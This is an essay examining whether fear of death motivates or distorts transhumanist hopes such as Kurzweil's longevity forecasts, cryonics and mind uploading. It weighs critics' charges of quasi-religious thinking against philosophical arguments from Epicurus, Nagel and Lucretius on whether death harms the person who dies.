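# Fear of death as a motive for visions of technological salvation

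## The promised escapes from death and the charge about motive

Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to overcome human biological limits, including ageing and death. Many transhumanists expect medicine or computing to defeat death, and some expect this within their own lifetimes. The best known is Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and author, now 78. He said at MIT in October 2025 that "by roughly 2032" a person who lives through a year will get the whole year back from scientific progress (MIT News, *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress*).

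Kurzweil uses the term "longevity escape velocity" for the point at which medical progress adds a year to a person's remaining life expectancy for each year they live. In a 2024 talk, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Could AI extend your life indefinitely?* (2025), he put the gain at four months per year, which leaves a net loss of eight months. If the gain exceeded twelve months, a person's remaining life expectancy would grow as they aged. His forecast therefore requires the yearly gain to triple in about eight years. A July 2026 Ynetnews article on the forecast notes that gains have lately slowed in the longest-living countries. Preventing early deaths was easier, and most deaths in those countries now come in old age.

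Escape velocity concerns life expectancy and would not make anyone immortal, since people would still die of accidents, violence and infections. A more careful name for the goal is indefinite life extension, meaning medical control of ageing that leaves no fixed limit to lifespan. Kurzweil told the radio programme "I don't guarantee immortality", though the programme also described his personal goal as not dying at all.

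Critics say that Kurzweil expects all this because he cannot bear to die, and some of their evidence comes from his own statements. Early in *Transcendent Man*, Barry Ptolemy's documentary about him, Kurzweil describes the loneliness of a person's last moments, says "I really can't bear it", and adds that he then goes back to thinking about how he is not going to die. *The Immortal Ambitions of Ray Kurzweil*, a review in Scientific American, faults the film for never addressing whether his father's death bears on his certainty that he will live to see the Singularity, the predicted point at which machine intelligence improves so fast that human life changes in ways no one can forecast. In *When Humans & Machines Merge*, the journalist Kushner traces Kurzweil's whole pursuit to his father's death.

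### Four routes

Rejuvenation medicine aims to repair or reverse the bodily changes of ageing. Partial reprogramming is a good example of where it stands in 2026. Shinya Yamanaka shared a Nobel Prize in 2012 for work in which four genes returned adult cells to an embryo-like state. A fully reprogrammed cell loses its specialised function, so researchers now switch on only three of the genes, hoping to make an old nerve cell behave like a young one while it remains a nerve cell. In 2020 David Sinclair's laboratory at Harvard and its collaborators used this method to reverse vision loss in aged mice and in mice with glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. Ledford (2026), in *World-first*, reported that Life Biosciences, a Boston company, had treated its first human patient. A virus carries the genes into the retinal cells whose fibres form the optic nerve. The genes are active only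 while the patient takes a particular antibiotic, so doctors can turn them off by stopping the drug.

By October the company had treated three people. Park (2026), in *Eye Cells May Have Been Rejuvenated for the First Time in People*, reported that the treatment appeared safe and that two of the three showed early signs of better vision. This is a first, but only in one organ and for one disease, and nobody has yet shown that the technique lengthens human life. The company's chief scientific officer told Ledford that the company is not currently aiming for whole-body rejuvenation. Researchers fear that reprogramming could make some cells cancerous, and Matt Kaeberlein, who co-founded a longevity medicine firm, thinks the eye is a sensible place to start because a failure there is less likely to kill the patient.

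Cryonics is the preservation of a legally dead person at very low temperature in the hope of later revival. Storage facilities already exist. Walsroder Zeitung's *Ewiges Leben zum Preis eines Hauses* ("Eternal life for the price of a house") describes a flat building in Arizona that holds dozens of steel cylinders, each nearly three metres tall. They need no power supply, and someone tops up the liquid nitrogen once a week. Revival is still only a hope, and the provider Tomorrow.bio says only that future medicine "might be able to" do it. McKenzie (2026), in *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival*, asked 334 US physicians how likely preservation under ideal conditions is to keep enough of the information in a brain for revival. The median answer was 25.5%, and 47.0% of the physicians found it implausible that preservation would enable revival.

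Tomorrow.bio's home page cites this survey as estimating a "relevant chance" that revival will work. But the 25.5% figure doesn't cover everything revival requires. The storage must also last long enough, and someone must invent a way to repair the tissue or read out the information in it. If each of those two conditions had a 50% chance of being met, the 25.5% would fall to about 6%. The physicians were also giving their opinion of a procedure that none of them has seen succeed.

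Mind uploading means copying the structure of a brain into a computer so that the person, or a copy, continues there. This would require scanning the brain, turning the scan into a working model and running it, and nobody knows how detailed the scan must be. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has some 86 billion, and a wiring map would still have to be turned into a working model. *Six wild ideas for perpetuating your mind* (2026), an MIT Technology Review feature, lists uploading alongside head transplants and frozen brains, and considers what the research might be good for if "cognitive immortality doesn't pan out". Even with better scanners, if the original brain survived the scan, there would be two candidates for being the same person, and one of them would still face death.

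The remaining route is superintelligent AI, which would be far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task and would speed up scientific research. Kurzweil's favourite evidence is AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. He told the radio programme Science Friday that people had worked out about 170,000 shapes before the system went through 200 million, and that it got them "exactly correct". That is too strong, because these are predictions and some are much more reliable than others. AI now helps researchers choose drug targets, but according to Ynetnews most longevity work is still at the stage of cell studies, animal trials or preliminary human research. Kurzweil expects simulated trials to replace trials on people and, in an essay for Fortune, predicts medical nanorobots that will patrol the blood and take over the work of organs. With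 these advances, he expects medicine to have largely overcome disease and ageing by the end of the 2030s. No such robots exist, and a simulated trial is only as reliable as its model of the body, which so far has to be checked by trying the drug on people.

Advocates often combine the routes. In the Fortune essay, Kurzweil predicts that AI-designed drugs will keep people alive through the 2020s until the nanorobots are ready. Cryonics is for those who die too early for either, and reviving them would require later medicine or uploading. The combination matters for the charge about motive because rejuvenation helps only people who are alive when it arrives, so someone who relies on it has a personal stake in an early date. The date matters less to a cryonics customer, since a body kept in liquid nitrogen could wait an extra century.

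### Three claims in one accusation

"He only believes it because he is afraid to die" runs together three claims:

1. Fear of death motivates the belief.
2. The fear distorts the way the believer handles evidence.
3. The belief is false.

Suppose a retired engineer looks into the glaucoma trial only because he dreads dying. He reads the cancer warnings as closely as the good news, and concludes that reprogramming has perhaps a one in ten chance of lengthening human lives in time to benefit him. Fear led him to form a view, but nothing is wrong with how he reached it.

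If he instead skims the warnings, takes early improvement in two patients' eyes as proof that ageing is reversible, and becomes certain that he will be treated in time, fear has distorted his reasoning. His belief could still turn out to be true by luck, because a safe whole-body treatment could go on sale in 2040 regardless of what he concluded in 2026.

Kurzweil's remarks in *Transcendent Man* are decent evidence of motive but weak evidence of distortion. To establish distortion, a critic has to show that he misjudges the evidence and that fear is the reason. The Scientific American reviewer offers some support for the first claim, complaining that the science behind Kurzweil's regimen of pills and supplements sometimes rests on a selective reading of the research. The claim about fear is harder to support. The same reviewer recalls that Kurzweil had also expected self-driving cars to be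 common by the time of the film, and it is difficult to see how fear of death would produce that mistake. A general faith in exponential progress would explain both errors. Facts about Kurzweil's feelings can't settle whether the 2032 forecast is false, because that is a question about biology.

### Fear, grief and wishing

Fear of death is an emotion of dread at the thought of dying or of no longer existing, and it can come and go in a minute. Some people dread the pain of dying, and others dread no longer existing. Death anxiety is a lasting tendency to feel such distress. Psychologists measure it by questionnaire, and a person who scores low can still be terrified on a bad flight.

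Grief is a response to losing someone else. A widower may be indifferent to his own death and want only to have his wife back, or to spare other people the same loss. Neither wish gives him a personal stake in living until 2032, and rejuvenation medicine cannot bring his wife back. Critics who attribute a belief to "fear of death" when they mean grief misidentify the motive and may look for the wrong signs of it.

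Motivated reasoning means handling evidence in a way shaped by the conclusion one wants to reach, for instance by checking unwelcome studies for flaws and accepting welcome ones without checking them. Wishful thinking means judging an outcome more likely because one wants it. The two often occur together, but someone can also feel sure of being cured without having weighed any evidence. Motivated reasoning can also support a pessimistic conclusion. A critic who has said for years that life extension is a fantasy may want the glaucoma trial to fail and interpret the results to fit that wish.

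Wanting something badly can lead a person to work for it without distorting their judgement. On the usual reckoning, a project is worth attempting when the chance of success, multiplied by the value of success to the person deciding, is greater than the value of what they would give up to try. A strong desire to live raises the value of success, which is not irrational, whereas wishful thinking raises the person's estimate of the chance. Someone who gives cryonics a 2% chance can sensibly pay for it if revival would be worth more than fifty times the price to them. Signing a cryonics contract or founding a longevity company is therefore not in itself a sign of distorted judgement.

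A scientist who joins a field makes its success slightly more likely, and can reasonably raise their estimate of its chances to match. But the increase should be about as large as their contribution, which for one person in a worldwide research effort is usually tiny, and would not justify predicting an unlikely outcome for the early 2030s.

### Becker and terror management theory

The anthropologist Ernest Becker did much to shape the modern form of the idea that fear of death lies behind beliefs that seem to be about something else. In *The Denial of Death* (1973), which won a Pulitzer Prize, he argued that people could not function if they were always conscious that they will die, and that they build much of their culture and character to keep that knowledge out of mind. Academics mostly dismissed the thesis as untestable. Three experimental psychologists who came upon his books in 1980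 disagreed and developed it into terror management theory, which Solomon, Greenberg and Pyszczynski (1998) set out in *Tales from the Crypt*. According to the theory, a shared worldview makes the universe seem stable and meaningful and sets standards for living well, and self-esteem is a person's sense of meeting those standards. Together they control the fear of death, partly by promising literal or symbolic immortality. Literal immortality is never dying, or living again, as in heaven or reincarnation. Symbolic immortality is living on through something that outlasts the body, such as one's works, nation or children.

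All four technological routes aim at literal survival, or as near to it as accidents allow, without relying on a god. That makes them an obvious case for the theory, and many critics have treated them as one. But Solomon and colleagues apply the theory to every worldview, including those of people who consider themselves free of religion. On their theory, a cryonics customer and a critic who expects to live on in her books are both managing a fear of death.

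## The critics' view: fear of death clouds judgement

In September 2007, a Hebrew online magazine asked Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, about Kurzweil's expectation of living on as software. Hofstadter said he thought Kurzweil was terrified of dying. He understood the feeling and was even "touched" by its intensity, but he thought it "badly distorts his vision" and clouds his scientific objectivity. Cohen and Nir-Buchbinder (2008) published the English text as *An Interview with Douglas R. Hofstadter, following "I am a Strange Loop"*.

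Hofstadter objects to the fear's effect on Kurzweil's reading of the science, not to the fear itself. His objection carries weight because he accepts a premise that many critics of uploading reject. He holds that a person's self, which he calls the soul without meaning anything religious, is a pattern, and that the same pattern in enough detail in another medium would be the same self. He therefore can't dismiss uploading as a confusion, but he complains that Kurzweil makes it look easy. In his summary of the plan, trillions of tiny robots swarm through the brain's blood vessels and report its wiring, a program uses the data to simulate the firing neurons, and the person wakes up in a computer. No one has to understand how a mind works at any stage. Hofstadter thought the steady improvement of computer hardware had persuaded Kurzweil that things unbelievable now would be routine in a few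 decades.

He put uploading "Centuries, at least" in the future, and added that he didn't really know and was no futurologist.

Hofstadter also objected on moral grounds. He found the vision repugnant and heard "Me, me, me!" under its idealistic surface. This objection is separate from the claim that fear clouds judgement, since a selfish person can still estimate the chances of uploading well. The charge of selfishness also doesn't fit the plan very closely, because Hofstadter's own account of it includes virtual worlds full of other people.

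Hofstadter thinks that fragments of a person's pattern, which he calls "soul-shards", live on in the brains of those who knew them well, and that Chopin survives a little in his music. When the interviewers asked whether his autobiographical books were an attempt at immortality, he said no, and called that a selfish goal too. A terror management theorist could still class soul-shards as a way of living on.

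### Signs of distortion

Critics point to the dates in these predictions, such as Kurzweil's forecast, noted by Metzinger (2017) in *Silicon Valley is selling an ancient dream of immortality*, that the Singularity will come in 2045 and people will multiply their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines. A single year is remarkably precise for something that depends on several inventions nobody has made. This precision is good evidence of overconfidence, but a general faith in exponential progress could explain it as well as fear could, as with Kurzweil's forecast about self-driving cars.

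Kurzweil's books also mix solid advice with speculation. The political philosopher John Gray describes one of them, *Transcend*, as a programme of diet, exercise, vitamin supplements and preventive medicine meant to keep readers alive until they can leave their bodies behind. Exercise and preventive medicine do help people live longer. A reader who checks that part and finds it sound may then trust the claims about uploading, which don't warrant it. Kurzweil may do the same, but the programme doesn't prove that he does, since someone who gave uploading a 1% chance would still have good reason to exercise.

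The difficulties that advocates ignore are better evidence of clouded judgement, because they show how someone handles an argument. Gray has proposed two. In an interview with Big Think, he said that most of a person is unconscious, so a program built from the conscious part would be a "thinned-out cartoon" of that person. This objection applies to a scheme that records only conscious thoughts, but not to a complete brain scan, which would also copy the structures behind unconscious processes.

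Gray's other objection is political, and harder to answer. In *Are Sergey Brin And Mark Zuckerberg God-Builders?*, he complains that believers in technological immortality write as if today's institutions would last forever. The last century had two world wars and a great depression. A frozen body would need liquid nitrogen every week through any upheavals of the next few centuries, and an uploaded mind would need somebody to run and defend its computers.

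Another sign is the promise of reunion with the dead. Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec both expect future computers to simulate dead people so closely that the copies will be as good as the originals. Truthdig's *The Mad Religion of Technological Salvation*, a review of a recent book by the science journalist Adam Becker, mentions Kurzweil's wish to recreate his father as a "Dad Bot". Nobody can scan a decayed brain, so a simulation would have to draw on letters, recordings and other people's memories, which hold far less information than a brain does. This sign is the one most closely connected with death, but it suggests grief for someone else more than fear for oneself.

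Hofstadter also gave a rival explanation for the whole list. He said that people who offer this vision usually strike him as "overgrown teen-age sci-fi addicts". A lifelong science fiction fan might well predict dates with confidence and skip the hard parts without being especially afraid to die.

### Salvation without God

Many critics think these features occur together because the vision is a religion expressed in secular terms. Robert Geraci, a religious studies scholar, has developed this argument in the most detail. In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) identifies three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism: alienation in the present world, longing for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of human beings so that they can live there in purified bodies. He finds all three in popular books on robotics and AI, especially those by Moravec and Kurzweil. The comparison below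 also draws on the fuller version of his argument in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010).

| | Ancient apocalypticism | Apocalyptic AI |
|---|---|---|
| The trouble with the present | Evil forces make good people suffer, and sin taints everyone | Bodies limit what people can learn and remember, and then fail |
| What will end it | God, according to a plan | Evolution and accelerating technology, which the authors think inevitable |
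| When | Soon | Soon |
| The new world | A kingdom free of evil | A virtual world of intelligent machines and uploaded minds |
| The new body | Glorified and angelic | Robotic at first, later virtual |
| The dead | They rise again | Powerful computers simulate them |

Geraci's comparison with religion fits the way Kurzweil describes his own work, which he has called a "spiritual quest". Kurzweil has also written of the need for a new religion, although most transhumanist groups describe themselves as philosophical or scientific.

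These authors count death among the problems of the present, but they do not always write about it as something to dread. Moravec thought the worst aspect of a person's death was the "wanton loss of knowledge and function", which is a complaint about waste. Geraci does not name fear as the main cause of these beliefs. He thinks Westerners hold them because apocalyptic ideas pervade their culture, and a person could absorb such ideas without being unusually frightened. He contrasts the West with Japan, where Shinto and Buddhist traditions allow objects to be sacred. When Japanese factories first installed industrial robots, Shinto priests sometimes performed rites for them. People there could give robots a religious meaning without hoping to transfer their minds into one. The Japanese presumably fear death as well, so the contrast suggests that culture shapes the form that hopes of technological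 salvation take. However, this is a single comparison, and Geraci wants considerably more data.

Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher, gives fear a much larger role. Much like Ernest Becker, he argues that people's knowledge of their own death creates a lasting demand for ways of denying it. In his view, religion met this demand first, and transhumanism is merely the latest form of "culturally evolved self-deception". This is the most sweeping version of the charge, and it mainly explains why such ideas spread. Fear of death would draw readers to Kurzweil's books even if his reasoning were flawless.

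Metzinger also relies on the certainty that everyone will eventually disappear for good. That is true, but it doesn't count against indefinite life extension, which would still leave people to die of accidents. He also finds the denial of death in nationalism, complacent secular humanism and the ambition to write a book that people will read centuries later. His charge therefore applies as widely as terror management theory does, and gives no reason to think transhumanism less credible than the rest.

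The Frailest Thing's *Jaron Lanier on the Religion of Singularity* (2010) excerpts a New York Times article in which Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, wrote that his fellow computer scientists are as terrified by the human condition as anyone else. They look for "an answer to death", and he thought this helped to explain the appeal of Singularity University, the California institution that Kurzweil co-founded. He called the result a new religion expressed through engineering. In an earlier critique, which the Foresight Institute excerpted, he wrote that if people can become machines they don't have to die, but only if they believe in machine consciousness. Fear of death could therefore bias what people believe about machine consciousness, because someone who is counting on uploading has a personal reason to find the arguments for it convincing. A psychologist could test whether such people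 judge those arguments more leniently than others do.

More recently, Lanier has described people who do not fit this explanation. Torres (2025), in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, quotes him as saying that he meets many AI workers who think it would be good to wipe out people and leave the future to AI. These workers share much of the Singularity story but have no plan to survive it. A defender of the fear theory could answer that they hope to live on symbolically, through the machines. But if welcoming human extinction counts as managing the fear of death, almost any view about the future would seem to count too.

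### Grief, power and hubris

In *The Immortalization Commission* (2011) and an essay, *Science and Its Obsession with Death* (2011), Gray traces the hope of a scientific escape from death back to Victorian England and revolutionary Russia. In England, a group founded the Society for Psychical Research to look for evidence that the mind survives the body. One of them, Frederic Myers, loved a married woman who killed herself, and he spent the rest of his life trying to reach her through mediums. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick spent decades on the search because he believed that without an afterlife there was no reason to live morally.

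The Russians were the "God-builders", Bolshevik intellectuals who expected science to defeat death. When Lenin died in 1924, one of them, the trade minister Leonid Krasin, built a refrigeration system to preserve the body in the hope that science could one day revive it. The body decayed anyway, with the skin darkening and the eyes sinking. Krasin wanted to try again with a better refrigerator from Germany, but the decay continued.

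Gray presents Kurzweil as heir to both groups, and finds uploading as incredible as a frozen Lenin waiting to return. But his history is mixed evidence that fear of death drives such hopes. Myers was grieving, Sidgwick was worried about the foundations of ethics, and Krasin wanted to bring back a leader. On Gray's telling, none of them was chiefly trying to save his own life. Gray also does not object to longer lives as such. In the essay on Brin and Zuckerberg he compares uploading to a "high-tech Rapture", a reference to the moment when some American Christians expect to rise to heaven, but he thinks major advances in life extension are likely fairly soon. He told Big Think that he might well accept some extra healthy years himself.

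Two recent books apply the argument to today's technology industry. One is *More Everything Forever* (2025) by Adam Becker, who has a doctorate in cosmology and is a different person from Ernest Becker. According to the Truthdig review, he regards Silicon Valley's promises as a sales pitch driven by "the primordial fear of death". In *Adam Becker Takes Aim at Silicon Valley Nonsense*, an interview by Hendrix (2025), he says the ideology also offers technology billionaires moral absolution and a sense of meaning. It promises that they won't have to worry about death once superintelligent AI arrives, and it persuades them that what is good for their businesses is good for humanity. The last of these is a financial motive, and if money alone would lead a billionaire to the same beliefs, fear of death may contribute very little. Adam Becker does not try to separate the two motives in the interview.

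The broadcaster and academic Aleks Krotoski reports on the same milieu in *The Immortalists*. A review of the book, *Big tech's futile attempt to kill death* (Smith-Ruiu, 2025), singles out her account of the belief that computing and chemistry can optimise a human being like a set of variables. Smith-Ruiu writes that this belief begins in "grief and fear" and turns into a public show of confidence. One of Krotoski's subjects is the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson, whose following has sermons and merchandise. Her publisher, Penguin, emphasises hubris instead, and describes technology leaders who see death as simply the next problem to solve. This is a different motive from fear, which makes a person need the problem to have a solution. A hubristic person assumes it has one because he has solved other problems, and he might not be afraid of death at all.

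The book objects that rich early adopters test treatments on themselves in private and then set the terms for everyone else. This objection would hold even if every treatment worked, and Smith-Ruiu is clear that the book does not accuse longevity research of fraud.

### How far the comparison with religion goes

Geraci thinks the apocalyptic books matter because they influence public debate and research funding, whether or not their predictions are plausible. He does not use "it's just a religion" as a refutation, though others often do.

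The likeness could have come about in several ways. Kurzweil and Moravec may have inherited the pattern from a Christian culture, as Geraci believes. Critics may have chosen the authors who fit it best. Geraci mentions one who doesn't quite fit, the engineer Kevin Warwick, who expects people to add computers to their brains and keep their bodies. Religious and technological writers may also be responding independently to the same wants. Most people would like to stay well, go on living and see their dead again, and any proposal to provide these things will sound like a description of heaven. Smith-Ruiu's review opens with a practice that was not the source of Silicon Valley's ideas, in which the Sakha of north-eastern Siberia ritually transfer a dead relative's spirit into a carved wooden object.

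Even if these visions were proven to come from religion, the technology might still work. People prayed for deliverance from smallpox long before vaccination ended the disease, and their prayers were no evidence against the vaccine. A reviewer in The Wilson Quarterly (2011) similarly objected that Gray tries to discredit cryonics and the Singularity through their "tainted lineage". Krasin's failure with a refrigerator in 1924 does not settle whether modern cryonics can work, which has to be judged by what its own methods do to brain tissue.

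The philosopher Stephen Cave told Guernica that every generation has had prophets who announce the coming defeat of death, and that only the vocabulary changes. This long record of failure is a sound reason to start with a low estimate of the chance that the next such prediction is right, whatever the person making it feels. Laboratory results can then raise that estimate.

Inevitability is the parallel in Geraci's comparison that has the most to do with judgement, because someone who regards an outcome as certain has little reason to consider evidence against it. Geraci reports that Kurzweil attributes experts' doubts to a linear view of history, in which they expect change to continue at its recent pace. This is probably true of some experts, but one could give the same reply to any doubter, including one with a specific technical reason for thinking that a brain scan cannot capture enough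 detail. The reply would not address that reason. However, Kurzweil gives dates for his predictions, so events can prove him wrong in a way that they cannot prove a believer in heaven wrong.

### Hofstadter's own wish

Hofstadter believed that AI would progress slowly and badly wanted it to, much as Kurzweil believes that he will survive and badly wants to. In the 2007 interview, Hofstadter said he would have been "extremely upset" if AI had come anywhere near human intelligence in the previous thirty years, because it would have made him fear that human minds were not deep. He hated the idea that a rigid machine might capture what he admired in people such as Chopin and Einstein, and he was very glad that AI still had a very long way to go.

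Progress was fast. In 2023 Hofstadter said on a podcast with Amy Jo Kim that it was traumatic to watch some of his core beliefs about the world collapse. He had once thought it would take hundreds of years for a computer to come close to a human mind. In Kim's *Doug Hofstadter*, he also explained what had changed his mind. He had long judged whether a system's words mean anything by whether they keep track of things in the real world, coherently and over a long time. By that test he now had to grant that chatbots' words often have meaning, and if so, that there were ideas behind the words and therefore some thinking. He accepted this even though ChatGPT had recently produced a "proof" that every number of the form 3*n* + 1 is odd, which fails at *n* = 1.

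Hofstadter told Horgan (2025), in *Hofstadter on Strange Loops, Beauty, Free Will, AI, God, Utopia and Gaza*, that he found a Singularity "very possible" and was very frightened. In about 1993 he had written an essay, "Who will be we, in 2493?", on whether humanity's machine successors would count as "us". He later changed the year in the title to 2093, and by 2025 he was wondering about 2033.

All of this concerns AI, but Hofstadter's forecast of centuries was about uploading. His answers to Horgan are about machines that replace people and don't mention copying a person into a machine. As Hofstadter summarises it, Kurzweil's route to uploading requires a complete wiring plan of the brain but no understanding of intelligence, so a capable chatbot is not evidence that anyone can make the plan. Superintelligent AI might speed up the research, which is a reason to shorten the estimate somewhat,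 but it doesn't show that Hofstadter was wrong about uploading in the way he was wrong about AI.

Hofstadter's mistake about AI did match his wish, which is the pattern he had seen in Kurzweil, but that isn't enough to conclude that the wish caused the mistake. According to Geraci, almost all the contributors to a 2008 special report on the Singularity in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum thought that a computer equal to the human brain was centuries away at the earliest. They can't all have been motivated by a wish to protect Chopin's music. Hofstadter had also learned to program in about 1960, when a single typing error could ruin a program, and years of working with such machines would make anyone expect slow progress. If his mistake has an innocent explanation, we should consider whether Kurzweil's faith in exponential trends has one too.

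The stronger evidence about Hofstadter is that he later gave up a cherished belief when the systems in front of him contradicted it, and said he hated the result. A critic who wants to show that Kurzweil's judgement is distorted should look for a case where he did the opposite and kept a claim about his own survival after the evidence contradicted it.

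## The advocates' view: death is bad and worth fighting

An advocate of life extension can admit to being motivated by fear, as Hofstadter charges, and still reject his conclusion. If death seriously harms the person who dies, it is reasonable to dread it and to try to prevent it. The best-known version of this reply is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant* (2005).

A huge dragon that nobody can hurt demands ten thousand people every evening. The king sends the old, who in this world are as vigorous as the young. Over the centuries the dragon grows, and the tribute rises to a hundred thousand people a day. The kingdom builds a railway to deliver the victims, and orators teach that being eaten by the dragon is part of being human. Then a researcher shows that a new material can pierce the dragon's scales. At a public hearing, the king's adviser on morality says it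 is a blessing that life is finite, but a small boy says he wants his granny back, and the king agrees to fund a missile. Twelve years later the missile kills the dragon, minutes after the last train has delivered a thousand more people, and the king asks why they started so late.

Bostrom's argument has two premises: the people in the fable have compelling moral reasons to kill the dragon, and our situation with ageing is closely analogous to theirs. He concludes that we have compelling moral reasons to get rid of ageing. He estimates that ageing kills about 70 people a minute, or a hundred thousand a day, the same number the dragon demands daily by the end of the fable. He wants to add healthy years, not years of sickness at the end of life. He returned to deaths from ageing in a 2026 paper on superintelligence.

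Few readers will side with the dragon, so the argument depends on how closely ageing resembles it. Killing a dragon leaves everyone as they were, whereas ending ageing would change how long people work, when they have children and how many people there are. Bostrom mentions some of these problems and trusts people to adapt. He also assumes that the grandmother's life would have stayed worth living however long it lasted, which some philosophers deny.

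In the fable, people at the hearing are moved by grief, and the king agrees to build the missile. The project becomes everyone's first priority only the next morning, out of fear, when a billion people realise that their own turn to die will come before the missile is ready.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky reaches the same conclusion by direct argument. In *Transhumanism as Simplified Humanism* (2007), he says that one should obviously save a six-year-old lying unconscious on a railway line, and cure a 45-year-old of a debilitating disease. He treats both as cases of a general rule that life and health are good and death and sickness are bad, and applies it to a 95-year-old dying of old age and a 120-year-old who is starting to feel ill. He argues that anyone who thinks the rule reverses at some age has to say which age, and why. He defines transhumanism as "loving life without special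 exceptions and without upper bound".

An opponent could answer him without naming an age. A life might stop being worth continuing because of what has happened to the person's desires, and that could occur at 60, at 600 or never. Also, a rescued child regains a life of familiar length, so her case is weak evidence about a life of ten thousand years.

Max More, a philosopher who helped to found modern transhumanism, emphasises choice. In *A Letter to Mother Nature* (1999), he thanks nature for the human brain, complains that people have to age and die "just as we're beginning to attain wisdom", and announces seven amendments to the human constitution. The first would end ageing and let each person decide how long to live. The sixth would remove emotional barriers to "rational self-correction", so More at least counted distorted thinking among the faults he wanted to repair. *Is death bad?*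 (2018), a blog essay, also argues for choice. It says that people should be able to postpone death, perhaps indefinitely, but that nobody should be forced to be immortal. It presents as unenviable the fate of the Cumaean Sibyl, who in the myth received a long life without lasting youth and shrivelled until only her voice was left.

### Epicurus's denial

Bostrom, Yudkowsky and More all assume that death harms the person who dies. The Greek philosopher Epicurus denied it. In his *Letter to Menoeceus*, written around 300 BCE, he tells his reader to get used to the belief that "death is nothing to us". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002), which its editors last revised in July 2026, reconstructs his reasoning in detail. In a shorter form it runs:

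1. Only pleasant and painful experiences are good or bad for a person in themselves.
2. Anything else is good or bad for her only if it causes her to have such experiences.
3. Being dead is not an experience and causes her none, because she no longer exists.
4. Therefore being dead is neither good nor bad for her.

Epicurus then concludes that if something causes no distress when it comes, it is groundless to be distressed by the prospect of it. He hoped that understanding this would make a mortal life enjoyable by "taking away the yearning after immortality", so he would have tried to rid Kurzweil of that yearning rather than help him stop ageing.

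The argument doesn't rule out fearing a painful process of dying. But it implies that a healthy 30-year-old woman who is killed in her sleep, and feels nothing, has not been harmed.

Its weak point is the claim that things can be good or bad for a person only by causing her experiences. An anaesthetic is good for a surgical patient because it spares her pain, even if it gives her no pleasure. If the same drug made her sleep through her daughter's wedding, it would be bad for her because of the joy she missed. If missing good experiences can be bad for someone who is asleep, it can also be bad for someone who is dead.

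### What death takes away

The American philosopher Thomas Nagel developed this answer in *Death* (1970). On his view, now usually called the deprivation account, death is bad because of the life it takes away, and not because being dead is unpleasant. The Stanford Encyclopedia states the account as a comparison between two whole lives:

*harm of a death = lifetime welfare if the person had not died then − actual lifetime welfare*

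Its example is Hilda, who dies painlessly at 25. Had she lived, she would have had 25 good years and then five bad ones. If each good year counts as +2 and each bad year as −1, the years she loses total +45, so on this account her death is bad for her. If she would instead have had 25 wretched years at −2 and five mildly pleasant ones at +1, the total is −45, and her death is good for her.

Nagel goes further and thinks experience is so valuable in itself that life is worth living even when the bad in it outweighs the good. This is hard to reconcile with the fact that most people would choose to have an operation under anaesthetic rather than without it. But advocates of life extension don't need Nagel's stronger claim, because they want to add healthy years.

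He also argues against the idea that what you don't know can't hurt you. He imagines an intelligent man whose brain injury leaves him with the mind of a contented infant. Most people would think something terrible had happened to the man, because of who he was and the life he could have been leading, even though he doesn't mind his condition and a baby in the same condition would not be unfortunate.

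An Epicurean can still ask when death harms the person who dies, since before death it hasn't happened and afterwards there is nobody to suffer it. Philosophers have defended nearly every possible answer, including before death, during it, after it and at no time. The last answer makes some sense because a comparison can be true without a date. Nagel points out that Abraham Lincoln was taller than Louis XIV, though they were never alive together and there is no date at which this was so. The claim that Hilda's life went worse than it would have if she had lived longer is also a comparison, and need not have a date either.

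Nagel is less sure about death in old age. People call Keats's death in his twenties a tragedy, but not Tolstoy's at 82. Nagel considers the objection that a limit normal for a species may be no misfortune, as blindness is no misfortune for a mole. He replies that a mole cannot appreciate sight, whereas living makes us familiar with the goods that death removes. He adds that inevitability does not make a thing less bad, since six months of agony before death would be just as unpleasant if everyone had to go through it. He concludes, tentatively, that "a bad end is in store for us all".

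Comparing two lives supports a more modest conclusion about any particular death, because the result depends on what would otherwise have happened. If a man of 90 died of pneumonia in 1900, and his heart would have failed within the year anyway, the pneumonia deprived him of less than a year of life. If doctors had been able to rejuvenate him, the same illness might have deprived him of centuries.

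Someone who sincerely expects rejuvenation in 2032 believes they would lose far more by dying in 2031 than a sceptic does, so it is reasonable for them to be more afraid. Even if believers in life extension turned out to dread death more than other people, a critic could not assume that the dread led to the belief, because the belief might have caused the dread.

### The time before birth

The Roman poet Lucretius, a follower of Epicurus, compared death with the time before birth. In *De Rerum Natura III*, he reminds his readers that they felt nothing when the wars with Carthage shook the world, because they did not yet exist. He calls that earlier time a mirror of the time after death and asks what is so horrible about it.

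This is right about being dead, and the deprivation account can accept it. Lucretius also observes that living longer does not shorten death, since a man who died yesterday will be dead for as long as one who died years ago. Nagel can agree, because he thinks the evil of death depends on the life a person loses. He remarks that Shakespeare has not so far received more of that evil than Proust, although Shakespeare has been dead much longer.

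The comparison is harder to answer as an objection to the deprivation account itself. If death is bad because of the life we lose, then missing years at the beginning should be as bad as missing years at the end. Hilda would have had a longer life if she had been born earlier or died later, yet hardly anyone regrets having been born too late.

Nagel replies that Hilda could have died later but could not have been born much earlier, because anyone born much earlier would have been a different person. But if a clinic stores a frozen embryo for thirty years before a woman carries it to term, it seems that the same individual could have been born decades sooner. Frederik Kaufman answers that the same organism could have been born sooner, but not the same person. On his view, a person is a particular stream of consciousness, and one that began thirty years earlier would have belonged to someone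 else. His defense of Nagel therefore depends on a disputed theory of what people are.

Another reply is that people care more about the future than the past. Most of us would much rather have a painful operation behind us than ahead of us, and Derek Parfit, a British philosopher, pointed out that we would rather have good things still to come. This bias explains why we mind death more than late birth, but it doesn't show that we are right to, and Parfit himself thought we would be better off without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia offers a justification based on plans. A woman halfway through writing a book can finish it only in the future, and thirty extra years before her birth would not help. This seems the best of the replies, because it also accounts for cases where the past does matter. For example, someone fated to die tomorrow would probably rather have a thousand glorious years behind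 them than fifty.

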